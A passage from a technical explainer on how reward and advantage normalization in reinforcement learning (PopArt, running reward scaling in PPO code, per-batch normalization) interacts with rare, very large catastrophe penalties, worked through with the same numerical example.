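# Reward and advantage normalization when penalties are rare and extreme

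## What do reward and advantage normalization do, and why can a rare huge penalty upset them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that turns a state into a set of probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over time. Most working systems also normalize rewards, or quantities computed from them, by rescaling them to a standard size before the networks learn from them. This usually helps, but it can go wrong when one kind of reward is both extremely rare and extremely large, such as a huge penalty for a disaster that almost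 never happens.

### Returns, critics, advantages and PPO

Training has to account for later rewards as well as the next one, so it uses the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each discounted by a factor gamma (γ, often 0.99) for every step of delay. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from a given state. The advantage of an action is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If the critic predicts a return of 20 and the agent immediately receives a penalty of 1,000 that ends the episode, the advantage is −1,020.

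Policy-gradient methods change the policy network in the direction

g = average over samples of [∇ log π(action | state) × advantage],

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. A step along g makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. Each sample pulls on the network in proportion to its advantage, so, other things equal, an advantage of −1,000 pulls a thousand times as hard as one of −1.

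Nobody knows the true advantage, so the algorithm has to estimate it. One estimate looks a single step ahead: δ = reward + γ × (critic's value of the next state) − (critic's value of this state). It has little noise but is only as good as the critic. At the other extreme, the algorithm can add up all the rewards that actually followed and subtract the critic's prediction, which is noisy but does not depend on the critic being right. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blended the two. Their estimator, GAE, is

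advantage at t = δ(t) + (γλ) δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …,

with λ between 0 (one step only) and 1 (all the rewards). For a catastrophe this means that the blame spreads backwards. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and a critic that saw nothing coming, the action taken ten steps before a penalty of 1,000 still receives about −540 of it.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which combines these parts. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it one of the most popular algorithms of its kind. In each iteration, the current policy runs for a fixed number of steps (the rollout) and GAE estimates the advantages. The algorithm then shuffles the samples, splits them into minibatches and makes several passes over them. According to the ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation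 Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, OpenAI's reference code uses 2,048 steps, 32 minibatches and 10 passes for simulated robots, or 64 samples per minibatch. Reusing data is risky because the policy drifts away from the one that gathered it. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the smaller of ratio × advantage and clipped ratio × advantage, where the clipped ratio stays between, for example, 0.8 and 1.2. Once the ratio leaves that range in the direction that increases ratio × advantage, moving it further no longer increases the quantity PPO maximizes.

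This clipping limits the ratio but not the advantage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, pointed out that every ratio starts at exactly 1, so the first gradient step of each iteration is the same as without clipping. An enormous advantage therefore affects that step at full size unless something else shrinks it first.

### Why training is sensitive to scale

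A step size that suits a network when rewards are around 1 may destabilize it when they are around 1,000. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, calculated the size of this effect for a network trained on squared error with plain gradient descent. The error and the weights of the last layer both grow in proportion to the targets. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the product of the two, so doubling the targets quadruples it. The policy is less affected. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, noted that its update grows linearly with the size of the returns.

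In supervised learning, an engineer can measure the labels beforehand and rescale them once, but in reinforcement learning the returns don't exist until the agent has acted, and they shift as it improves. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found in *Return-based Scaling* that losses could differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games. Hessel and colleagues trained a single agent on 57 Atari games at once. Its median result was 0.3 percent of human level with the original scores and 107 percent when the system normalized each game's returns. This method used a separate scale for each game, but within a single task, a catastrophic penalty shares a scale with all the other rewards by default.

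Three normalization schemes are common. PopArt, from van Hasselt and colleagues, normalizes the critic's targets and adjusts the critic's last layer so that its predictions do not jump when the scale changes. Running reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Per-batch advantage normalization subtracts the batch mean from the advantages and divides by the batch standard deviation. In each scheme, the divisor is the scale estimate, sigma (σ), and the samples used to compute it form the normalization window.

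| Scheme | What it divides | Statistic | Window | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt | The critic's targets, after subtracting their mean | Moving standard deviation of the targets | Recent targets, older ones fading exponentially | The critic; in the version of Hessel and colleagues, the policy too |
| Running reward scaling | Each reward, with no mean subtracted | Standard deviation of the running discounted reward sum | All steps since training began | Critic and policy, since both learn from the rewards |
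| Per-batch advantage normalization | Each advantage, after subtracting the batch mean | Standard deviation of the advantages in the batch | One minibatch, for instance 64 samples | The policy only |

The effect of reward and advantage normalization varies across ordinary tasks. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated walking and running tasks. Normalizing the critic's targets (without PopArt's correction of the last layer) was crucial on two of the tasks, helped slightly on two and clearly hurt on the fifth. Per-batch advantage normalization made little difference. On similar tasks, Engstrom and colleagues found that PPO needed reward scaling to reach its best scores within the settings they searched. None of these tasks contains a rare penalty hundreds of times larger than the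 usual reward, so the results provide little evidence about that case.

### A penalty of 1,000, once in 10,000 steps

The worked example throughout uses the same numbers. The ordinary signal, meaning the rewards or advantages of uneventful steps, has standard deviation s = 1. A catastrophe carries a penalty of size C = 1,000. The catastrophe rate p, the probability that a given step is a catastrophe, is 1 in 10,000. With rollouts of 2,048 steps, a catastrophe occurs about once every five rollouts.

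A penalty of this size may look like overkill, but a rare event needs a large penalty in order to count at all. Suppose a shortcut earns the agent an extra 0.05 of reward per step and brings with it the 1-in-10,000 risk. At C = 1,000 the expected cost of the risk is p × C = 0.1 per step, and the best policy avoids the shortcut. At C = 100 the expected cost is 0.01 and the best policy takes it. (This leaves aside any reward lost because the catastrophe ends the episode.)

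There is also a theoretical reason to choose a large penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied control problems with a set of failure states to avoid. They proved that some finite penalty is always enough to make the optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can, while still being the best of the safe controllers. Any larger penalty also works, which favors erring on the high side because the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. However, the theorem applies to exact solutions. Massiani and colleagues warn that with learned, approximate solutions, an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or a numerically ill-conditioned problem, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice in practice.

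A rare, huge penalty affects the standard deviation used for normalization far more than it affects the average reward, because the standard deviation is computed from squared deviations. If a catastrophe has probability p = 1/10,000 per step and penalty C = 1,000, it lowers the average reward by only 0.1 per step but adds about p × C² = 100 to the variance, compared with 1 from the ordinary signal. Catastrophes then supply 99 percent of the variance, and the standard deviation over a very long window is about 10 instead of 1. Over a window of 64 samples, it is almost always about 1, because almost every such window contains no catastrophe.

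### When rescaling is harmless

None of this would matter much if σ were fixed. Multiplying every reward, including the penalty, by the same positive constant k multiplies every return by k, and therefore every policy's expected return J. If J(π₁) > J(π₂), then kJ(π₁) > kJ(π₂), so the ranking of policies does not change. With k = 1/10, the ordinary signal has standard deviation 0.1 and the penalty is 100, still a thousand times that standard deviation.

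With an accurate critic, all advantages also scale by k, so the policy gradient changes in length but not direction. The same is true of PPO's clipped objective, because the advantage multiplies both the clipped and unclipped terms. Adam, the optimizer in most PPO code, mostly cancels the change in length by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size.

When the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, subtracting the mean reward from every reward changes the value of staying alive, which may change the best policy. Running reward scaling avoids this problem because it divides rewards without subtracting the mean.

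So any harm from normalization has to come in through departures from constant scaling, and real systems contain several.

Clipping is the most obvious way to limit a huge penalty. After scaling the rewards, PPO implementations usually clip them to a range such as −10 to 10. If σ is 1, a penalty of 1,000 becomes 10, while most ordinary rewards are unchanged. The Atari version of the code keeps only the sign of each reward, so −1 and −1,000 both become −1. Van Hasselt and colleagues objected to reward clipping because it changes the objective and sometimes produces qualitatively different behavior. In their example, the game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, which clipping turns into 1. PPO code also commonly caps the overall length of each gradient at 0.5, which limits how far a batch can move the network, however extreme its rewards. Some versions also clip changes in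 the critic's predictions, so moving a prediction by more than about 0.2 per iteration doesn't reduce the loss further. A critic trained on unscaled rewards would then need roughly 5,000 iterations to learn that a state is worth −1,000.

A scale that changes between batches also breaks the invariance, though less obviously. Dividing every update by the same constant changes only the length of their sum. If each batch's update gᵢ is divided by that batch's own standard deviation σᵢ, the sum becomes g₁/σ₁ + g₂/σ₂ + …, which generally points in a different direction from g₁ + g₂ + …. The damage would be limited if the divisors were unrelated to what the batches contained, but a catastrophe raises the standard deviation of its own batch. Running statistics cause a slower form of the same problem, because they divide the same penalty by different amounts early and late in training.

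Rescaling rewards can also change the relative weight of the terms in PPO's objective. Schulman and colleagues' full objective combines the clipped policy term with a critic loss, weighted by c₁, and an entropy bonus, weighted by c₂. The entropy bonus encourages exploration by favoring a somewhat random policy, and it does not depend on rewards. Dividing the rewards by 10 therefore makes the bonus ten times as large relative to them. It also cuts the critic's squared error by a factor of 100, which shifts the balance between policy and critic where they share a network. Per-batch advantage normalization cancels the effect of a constant rescaling on the policy term, but not on the critic loss.

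These departures can cause two failures. In the first, the penalty inflates σ, and dividing by σ shrinks the ordinary reward signal until it is too small, relative to the fixed-size terms or the noise, for the agent to learn its everyday task. This can happen even if the ratio between the penalty and the ordinary reward is unchanged.

In the second case, clipping or uneven scaling shrinks the penalty relative to the ordinary signal, so the agent trains against a smaller penalty than the designer specified. The quantity to watch is the effective penalty, which is the penalty that reaches the policy update, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary signal. In the running example it should be 1,000. If it is only 30, the expected penalty for the shortcut falls from 0.1 per step to 0.003, well below the 0.05 reward it brings. The agent then learns to take the shortcut, and because catastrophes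 are so rare, the training curves may look better than before.

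## What does PopArt do when one target is far larger than the rest?

PopArt came out of work on Atari games. In 2015 the deep Q-network (DQN) learned many of these games with the same settings. DQN has no separate policy network. It predicts the return of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest prediction. Because scores differ so much between games, DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes the agent maximize how often rewards arrive rather than their total. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with one throw per episode, where clipping makes any policy that knocks down at least one pin optimal. In the running example, clipping cuts the expected penalty for the risky shortcut from 0.1 per step to 0.0001.

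Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train stably without clipping rewards. Their method, PopArt (short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the critic's targets, the numbers that the critic learns to predict. In DQN, a target is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

### The algorithm

The critic's lower layers turn a state x into a list of features h(x). A linear last layer with weights w and bias b turns those into a normalized prediction n(x) = w·h(x) + b. The prediction in the original units is

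v(x) = σ n(x) + μ,

where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets. For each new target Y, PopArt does the following.

1. It updates two moving averages, one of the targets and one of their squares, with a small step size β: μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY². The new scale is σ = √(ν − μ²).
2. It rescales the last layer to cancel the change: w ← (σ_old/σ_new) w and b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new.
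3. It takes a gradient step that moves n(x) towards the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, using the new μ and σ.

The second step, the "Pop" half of the name, changes w and b so that σ_new(w_new·h + b_new) + μ_new equals σ_old(w_old·h + b_old) + μ_old for every state, whatever the lower layers compute (Proposition 1 of the paper). Without this step, changing σ would change every prediction at once. If σ jumped from 1 to 10 and μ from 0 to −0.1, the critic's prediction for a state it had correctly valued at 0.5 would become 4.9.

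When a target is far larger than any before it, PopArt needs to update its statistics before the gradient step. Otherwise the critic would train on the new target at the old scale. Schaul and colleagues call it imperative to include a record-sized reward in the statistics before learning from it, and add, "speaking from experience", that this takes care in agents that collect data on many machines or replay old data. If β is small, the statistics can also adapt too slowly. Pohlen and colleagues put PopArt into an Atari agent that learned partly from human demonstrations, and it did significantly worse than their own method, which compresses large values with a nonlinear function. They suspected, but did not separately test, that the demonstrations put highly rewarding states into the batches from the start, before the moving averages had adapted.

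### No normalized target can exceed a fixed bound

If PopArt updates its statistics with a new target before normalizing it, the normalized target always lies between −√((1 − β)/β) and +√((1 − β)/β), whatever the targets are (Proposition 2). For β = 0.0001, the limit is just under 100 in either direction.

The proof is short. Let d = Y − μ_old be the distance of the new target from the old mean. The new mean is μ_old + βd, so the distance that remains is (1 − β)d. Working out ν − μ² gives the new variance:

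σ_new² = (1 − β)σ_old² + β(1 − β)d².

Dividing the square of the remaining distance by this variance gives

((Y − μ_new)/σ_new)² = (1 − β)d² / (σ_old² + βd²).

Since σ_old² cannot be negative, the right-hand side is at most (1 − β)/β. It gets close to this limit when βd² is much larger than σ_old², because the target then contributes nearly all of the variance that PopArt uses to normalize it.

### One target of −1,000

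In the running example, μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.0001. If a single target of −1,000 arrives, the mean moves to −0.1 and the average of squares rises from 1 to about 101, so σ becomes 10.05. The normalized target is −999.9/10.05, or about −99.5. The critic can still represent the penalty in full, because 10.05 × (−99.5) − 0.1 is about −1,000. But ordinary targets shrink about tenfold when normalized, so two states whose values differ by 1 now differ by about 0.1 in the units in which the network learns.

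A larger penalty would hardly change the normalized target. Raising C to 10,000 moves it only from −99.5 to −99.99, but σ rises to 100, so ordinary differences shrink a hundredfold. Above about 1/√β, which is 100 here, increasing the penalty further has little effect except to compress the ordinary signal.

The scale then recovers slowly. After t ordinary targets, σ² is about 1 + 100 × 0.9999^t, so σ falls to 5 after 14,000 updates, to 2 after 35,000 and to 1.1 after 62,000. With one update per step, the next catastrophe comes after 10,000 updates on average, when σ is still about 6. The chance that the last 35,000 steps contain no catastrophe is 3 percent, so σ stays above 2 for almost all of training.

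Minibatches smooth this out but don't prevent it. PopArt averages the targets and their squares over the batch before updating, so one target of −1,000 in a batch of 32 has 1/32 of the weight. It raises σ from 1 to only about 2, and its normalized value is about −490 (the limit rises to √(32/β), or 566). But 32 times as many updates contain a catastrophe, so σ still settles near 10. The long-run average of σ² is about 101, whatever the batch size and β.

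Assuming a single large target can also understate the effect on σ. The penalty enters the return of every state that led up to it, so a critic that learns from multi-step returns gets several large targets per catastrophe. With γ = 0.99, one catastrophe raises σ to about 22 with five-step targets and to about 70 with full returns from a long episode.

β controls how strongly and for how long a spike inflates the scale. The table gives the same worked example, with one target of −1,000 and σ = 1 beforehand, for four values of β.

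| β | σ just after the spike | Normalized penalty | Limit on any normalized target | Ordinary updates until σ is below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | −99.5 | 100 | 35,000 |
| 0.0003 | 17.3 | −57.6 | 57.7 | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | −9.95 | 9.95 | 800 |
| 0.316 | 465 | −1.47 | 1.47 | 30 |

Van Hasselt and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for Atari, and Hessel and colleagues set it to 0.0003 in their multi-task agent. Later papers use similar values. *SHRED* (2026), which trains simulated road users by self-play, keeps separate PopArt statistics for each type of road user, with a decay of 0.9997, equivalent to a β of 0.0003 per time step. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses 0.0003, with separate statistics for each kind of reward and a lower limit on σ.

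A large β ends the inflation quickly, as the table shows, but it also makes σ depend on a handful of recent targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues plotted normally distributed targets after normalization with β = 0.5. All of them lay between −1 and 1, and the distribution no longer looked normal. They also describe a version that sets the scale by percentiles, and leave open whether the mean and variance are the best choice.

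### How a large scale slows ordinary learning

So far, the only effect on the ordinary signal is that its values are smaller. How much this reduces learning depends on the layer. Proposition 3 proves that PopArt with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is equivalent to a method the paper calls normalized SGD, which doesn't normalize targets. Normalized SGD trains an ordinary network on errors in the original units and multiplies the updates to all layers below the last by 1/σ². If both methods start from the same weights and run through the same data, their lower layers and predictions are identical.

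PopArt shrinks the lower layers' updates by a factor of σ² because those updates depend on the error times the last layer's weights, and PopArt divides both by σ. In the last layer, the scaling cancels out because the normalized weights move in proportion to error/σ, and converting back to the original units multiplies that change by σ.

When σ rises from 1 to 10, a given error changes the lower layers about a hundredth as much as before. This protects them from the catastrophe itself, because an error of 1,000 changes them only about ten times as much as an ordinary error of 1 did before the spike, instead of a thousand times. But it also slows learning from ordinary errors afterwards. If the critic needs a new feature to tell two uneventful states apart, and learning it would have taken 10,000 updates before the spike, it takes about a million while σ stays at 10.

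The last layer still learns at its original speed, so the critic can learn differences that its existing features express, but large errors also keep their full effect on that layer. With a step size of 0.0001, an error of 1,000 in one state's value shifts the prediction for another state by 0.1 times the dot product of the two states' feature vectors. If the dot product is 10, the other state's value moves by 1, which is one standard deviation of the ordinary signal.

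Adam undoes most of a steady hundredfold slowdown, but only after its running estimate of the gradient's size recovers from the spike, which takes several thousand updates with the usual decay of 0.999. Its steps are then about as large in normalized units as they were before the spike, so they move the predictions roughly ten times as far in the original units. At that point, the problem is more that ordinary values are noisy than that they change slowly. Van Hasselt and colleagues regard PopArt and Adam as complementary, but the exact equivalence holds only for plain SGD.

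### An experiment with rare large targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues built a small regression problem to study rare, large targets. The network receives a random whole number between 0 and 1,023, written in binary, and has to output that number. Every 1,000 samples are followed by one whose input is sixteen ones and whose target is 65,535. The network has 16 inputs and three hidden layers of ten units each. They compared plain SGD, normalization without correcting the last layer ("Art"), and full PopArt. They tuned each method's step sizes by grid search and ran each method 50 times on 5,000 samples, measuring the error on each sample before training on it.

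| Method | Best step size for the network | Best β | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.0003 | – | Error almost flat between spikes |
| Art only | 0.003 | 0.0001 | Learns faster, but large errors after each spike |
| PopArt | 0.003 | 0.316 | Much lower error than either |

Plain SGD needed a small step size to stay stable when the rare large targets appeared, so it learned the ordinary numbers too slowly. Art could take steps ten times as large as SGD's, but each change of scale changed its predictions for small numbers. PopArt avoided both problems. Because changing the scale didn't disrupt its predictions, it could use a β more than 3,000 times that of Art. RMSprop, which rescales each component of the gradient, did about as well as plain SGD.

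The result is good evidence that the correction of the last layer matters. It is weaker evidence about a catastrophe in reinforcement learning, because the best β was 0.316. At that value, no normalized target can exceed about 1.5. By the formula above, σ also returns to the spread of the ordinary numbers within roughly 25 samples after a large target, so the scale is inflated only 2 or 3 percent of the time. With the β of 0.0001 that the same paper uses for Atari, it would be inflated throughout.

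The rare input is also easy to distinguish. Numbers up to 1,023 need only ten binary digits, so the other six are 1 in the rare sample and 0 in all others, and the rare input always has the same target. By contrast, a state that leads to disaster once in 10,000 visits looks the same every time, so the critic has to learn a small average penalty from targets that are nearly always ordinary and very occasionally −1,000.

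On Atari, the same paper compared Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, using clipped rewards against the same agent using PopArt and the true rewards. PopArt did at least as well on 32 of 57 games. The median difference was +0.4 percent and the mean +34 percent, with large gains on some games and large losses on others. PopArt also brought the typical gradient sizes of 95 percent of the games within a factor of 100 of one another. Without clipping or PopArt, they spanned more than six orders of magnitude.

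### Dividing the policy gradient as well

DQN picks the action with the highest predicted value, and a common scale doesn't change which prediction is highest. In agents with a separate policy network, however, the scale affects the size of the policy updates. Hessel and colleagues extended PopArt to these agents by multiplying ∇ log π by (G − μ)/σ − n(x), where G is the estimated return. Since v(x) = σ n(x) + μ, the mean cancels and the multiplier equals (G − v(x))/σ, which is the usual advantage divided by σ.

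The multi-game agent also had a separate critic output for each game. A control agent with the separate outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than the plain baseline, so the gain came from the rescaling, not the extra outputs. On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, PopArt raised the mean score on the test version from 58.4 to 72.8 percent of human level.

When an agent uses a single σ, a rare catastrophe inflates it, and dividing by σ then shrinks ordinary advantages in the policy update. At σ = 10, an advantage of 1 becomes 0.1, so the entropy bonus has more influence relative to it. Hessel and colleagues tuned the weight of this bonus automatically during training, which may hide the problem.

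The order of the updates also matters more here than in the critic. Their implementation takes the gradient step first and then updates the statistics. They mention the reverse order as an option for faster rescaling but found it unnecessary. With the gradient first, the bound of Proposition 2 no longer holds, and a catastrophe after a long quiet period reaches both networks at nearly its full 1,000. But σ is fixed before the current step can affect it, so catastrophes and ordinary steps get the same divisors on average, and the effective penalty stays at 1,000.

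When PopArt updates its statistics first, each catastrophe raises the σ that it is divided by, while the ordinary steps before it were divided by a smaller σ. Averaged over catastrophes at random times in the running example, the effective penalty falls to about 540 for β = 0.0001. It falls to about 11 for β = 0.01, because σ is near 1 for most ordinary steps and near 100 for each catastrophe. Updating the statistics first therefore protects the critic from a spike but can remove most of the penalty from the policy update.

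Their implementation also makes the scale erratic because it averages the targets within each 100-step rollout and updates the statistics once with the result. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 on the last step of a rollout lowers the average to about −634, because it counts towards the return of every earlier step. A penalty that ends an episode on the first step of a rollout lowers the average to only −10. The same penalty can therefore raise σ from 1 to 11 or leave it almost unchanged, depending on where the rollout began.

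### Tests with all rewards rescaled, and one with a real spike

Most tests of PopArt in actor-critic agents multiply every reward by the same factor. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that PopArt helped A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, across several orders of magnitude of reward scale in a small task of moving left or right along a line. Tuning the learning rate for each scale could work as well on that task, but not on larger problems. The optimizers Adam and RMSprop also gave some robustness to reward scale, but less than PopArt.

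*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, September 2026) repeated the comparison on Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. Luo trained each version of A2C 12 times at each scale, for 116,000 steps with β = 0.01. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
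| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fully restored training when the rewards were too large. It slightly hurt performance at the normal scale, and with tiny rewards A2C learned nothing with or without it. Luo checked whether the lower limit on σ caused this failure and found that σ never reached the limit. For plain A2C, the entropy bonus is a plausible cause, since its weight stayed at 0.01 while the rewards shrank to a thousandth of their normal size. The same would apply to the PopArt version if it normalized only the critic.

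A uniform change of scale is an easier test for PopArt than a rare spike. When every target becomes a thousand times larger, σ only has to adapt once, and the targets keep their relative sizes. With a rare penalty, no single σ suits both the penalty and the ordinary targets, and the estimate of σ shifts each time the penalty occurs.

The Atari game Asterix produces such a target by accident. Its six-digit score counter resets to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on the game with PopArt and with their own method, which divides the critic's errors by a scale computed from all the data since training began. With PopArt, the scale made large jumps and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly, which they attribute to PopArt's short memory. With their method, both the scale and the learning remained stable.

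The Asterix results are the most direct evidence on how PopArt handles a rare, enormous penalty, but they come from one game, and the two methods differ in more than their memory. The penalty also affects only agents that play very well, and the best policy is to stop scoring just before the counter resets. The collapses could have happened because ordinary rewards became too small to learn from, or because an error of a million disrupted the last layer.

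Judging by the arithmetic, the main danger for the critic is that the penalty drowns out ordinary rewards, making ordinary states hard to tell apart. PopArt keeps the penalty in the values the critic represents, so a state one step from certain disaster can still have a value of −1,000. But difficulty telling ordinary states apart affects safety as well as everyday performance, because the average penalty from a rare risk is about the size of an ordinary reward. For the shortcut in the running example, the critic has to learn a net difference of 0.05 per step, which is only 0.005 in normalized units at σ = 10.

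## What does scaling rewards by a running standard deviation do to the penalty?

Running reward scaling changes the rewards before they reach the critic or the policy, so its effect on the penalty carries into both. PopArt, by contrast, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the critic's targets. Running reward scaling spread by way of OpenAI's PPO code, and Engstrom and colleagues list it among several features of that code that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out.

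### The algorithm

The code keeps a running sum R, which starts at zero, and does four things with each reward r:

1. It updates the sum: R ← γR + r.
2. It adds the new R to a running estimate of the mean and variance of all the sums so far.
3. It divides r by σ, the standard deviation from step 2, without subtracting a mean.
4. It clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10, though some versions use −5 and 5.

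The code has to scale each reward before future rewards arrive, so it uses R, the sum of past rewards, in place of the return, which sums future ones. This assumes that the two vary by about the same amount. According to Gymnasium's *Reward Wrappers*, the aim is for discounted returns to have a variance of about 1.

If rewards are independent and γ = 0.99, the discounted running sum of rewards has 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, times the variance of a single reward. Dividing each reward by the standard deviation of that sum gives scaled rewards a standard deviation of only about 0.14. A limit of 10 is about 70 of these standard deviations away, so an ordinary reward almost never reaches it.

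In this worked example, the running sum of ordinary rewards has a standard deviation of 1, and the effective penalty is measured relative to that. If single rewards had a standard deviation of 1 instead, the standard deviation of the sum would rise to about 7, but the main result below would change only from 100 to about 120.

### One catastrophe, in the order of the code

The order of the steps matters, and *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* shows it clearly. This module is part of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, and contains VecNormalize, a wrapper between the environments and the agent. Suppose training has run for a long time at the usual catastrophe rate, and then a penalty of 1,000 ends the episode.

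The wrapper adds the raw penalty to the running sum, which drops to about −1,000, and updates the variance with the new sum. The long-run σ is about 10.05, by the arithmetic in the first section. The wrapper then divides the penalty by σ to get −99.5 and clips the result to −10. Because the episode is over, it resets the running sum to zero.

In the original units, the clipped value of −10 corresponds to −10 × 10.05, or about −100, so the clip has cut the effective penalty from 1,000 to 100. Both failures therefore happen together. The full, unclipped penalty inflates σ, which shrinks each ordinary reward to a tenth of the size it would have without catastrophes. The clip then removes nine tenths of the penalty's weight relative to those rewards.

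For the shortcut from the first section, the expected penalty falls from 0.1 per step to 0.01, while the extra reward is still 0.05, so an agent that learns perfectly from the clipped rewards will take the shortcut.

Raising C to 10,000 does restore the penalty. σ rises to 100, so the scaled penalty, still clipped to −10, is equivalent to an unscaled penalty of −1,000. But ordinary rewards shrink to a hundredth of their normal size. As long as the clip is active, the effective penalty is 10σ, so it can only grow if ordinary rewards shrink by the same factor.

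The clip helps a critic trained on squared error because its occasional large errors are 10 instead of 100. Before clipping, catastrophes supply 99 percent of the variance in the scaled rewards' running sum. After clipping, they add a variance of about p × 10² = 0.01, roughly the same as the ordinary rewards, whose scaled variance is 1/101. It is unclear whether this improves learning in practice, and ICLR Blog Track found no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps.

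The clipping is also easy to miss. The agent receives −10 whether the penalty is 1,000 or 10,000. VecNormalize has a function that converts a scaled reward back by multiplying it by σ, but it returns about −100 for a clipped penalty of 1,000. Only a separate function, which returns the original rewards of the latest step, gives the −1,000.

### The rarer the catastrophe, the smaller the penalty

The clip caps the penalty at 10σ, and catastrophes make σ large, so the penalty for one catastrophe depends on how many others there have been. In the long run, σ is √(1 + pC²). If 1 step in 10,000 is a catastrophe, σ is about 10 and the effective penalty is about 100, but at 1 in a million, σ is only 1.4 and the effective penalty is 14. For a large C, the clip is active whenever catastrophes make up less than about 1 percent of steps. The fraction of the penalty left after clipping is then roughly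 10√p, as long as catastrophes account for most of the variance.

The first catastrophe of a run shows this most clearly. Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments, computes the running variance with a formula that gives every sample the same weight. If a new value lies a distance d from the mean of n earlier ones, then

σ_new² = n/(n + 1) × σ_old² + n/(n + 1)² × d².

This is PopArt's update with a step size of β = 1/(n + 1), which shrinks during training. The bound from the previous section also applies, so a new value can lie at most √n standard deviations from the updated mean. A single penalty can therefore far exceed the limit of 10 only once there are well over 100 samples.

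The table applies the formula to a first penalty of 1,000 that arrives after n ordinary samples.

| Ordinary samples before the first catastrophe | σ just after | Penalty before clipping | Penalty after clipping, in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | −10.1 | −990 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | −31.6 | −316 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −99.5 | −100 |
| 100,000 | 3.3 | −302 | −33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | −707 | −14 |

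An agent that has a catastrophe in its first hundred steps receives nearly the whole penalty, but its ordinary rewards become very small. An agent that has run safely for a million steps keeps its ordinary rewards almost unchanged, and its first catastrophe is penalized about as much as an unusually bad episode. A designer would want the opposite, since the penalty is meant to remove a well-trained agent's few remaining failures but is weakest for that agent.

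Changing the clipping limit changes all of these numbers in proportion, except that the penalty can't exceed 1,000. Engstrom and colleagues tuned a version of PPO without ratio clipping and settled on reward limits of 2.5 for a hopping task, 10 for a humanoid and 30 for a two-legged walker. At σ = 10, those limits would give effective penalties of about 25, 100 and 300. Tuning the limit for ordinary performance can therefore change the weight of the catastrophe penalty by a factor of 12.

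### The critic's predictions do not follow the scale

When σ changes, PopArt rewrites the critic's last layer so that the critic's predictions stay correct. Running reward scaling has no such step. If the first catastrophe comes after 10,000 steps and raises σ from 1 to 10, every later ordinary reward shrinks tenfold, but the critic keeps predicting returns at the old scale.

In a task where the average reward is 0.02 per step, suppose the critic correctly predicts a value of 2 for an ordinary state before the jump. Afterwards the scaled reward is 0.002 and the correct value is 0.2, but the critic still predicts 2. The one-step advantage estimate becomes 0.002 + 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.018, when it should average zero. With λ = 0.95, GAE adds up these errors to about −0.3. That bias is about three times the standard deviation of the ordinary advantages, which has shrunk to about 0.1.

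Subtracting the batch mean from the advantages removes only the part of this error that is the same for every sample. Each one-step estimate now combines a reward at the new scale with the difference between two of the critic's predictions at the old scale, so that difference is weighted ten times as heavily as the reward. The problem lasts until the critic has relearned its values. Van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same fault in their regression experiment when they normalized the targets without correcting the last layer.

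Later catastrophes change the scale much less, because each has less weight in the average. If one occurs exactly every 10,000 steps, the second raises σ from 7.1 to 10, and the tenth raises it from 9.5 to 10. By a million steps, one more catastrophe changes σ by about half a percent. The divisor is then almost constant, so without the clip the effective penalty would stay close to 1,000.

### Gymnasium has no clip, but can count the penalty fifty times

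Gymnasium's version of the scheme, the NormalizeReward wrapper, divides by σ and does nothing further, so its long-run effective penalty is about 1,000. Ordinary rewards may become too small, and a detail at the end of episodes makes this considerably worse.

For a single environment, the wrapper updates the sum as

R ← γ × R × (1 − terminated) + r,

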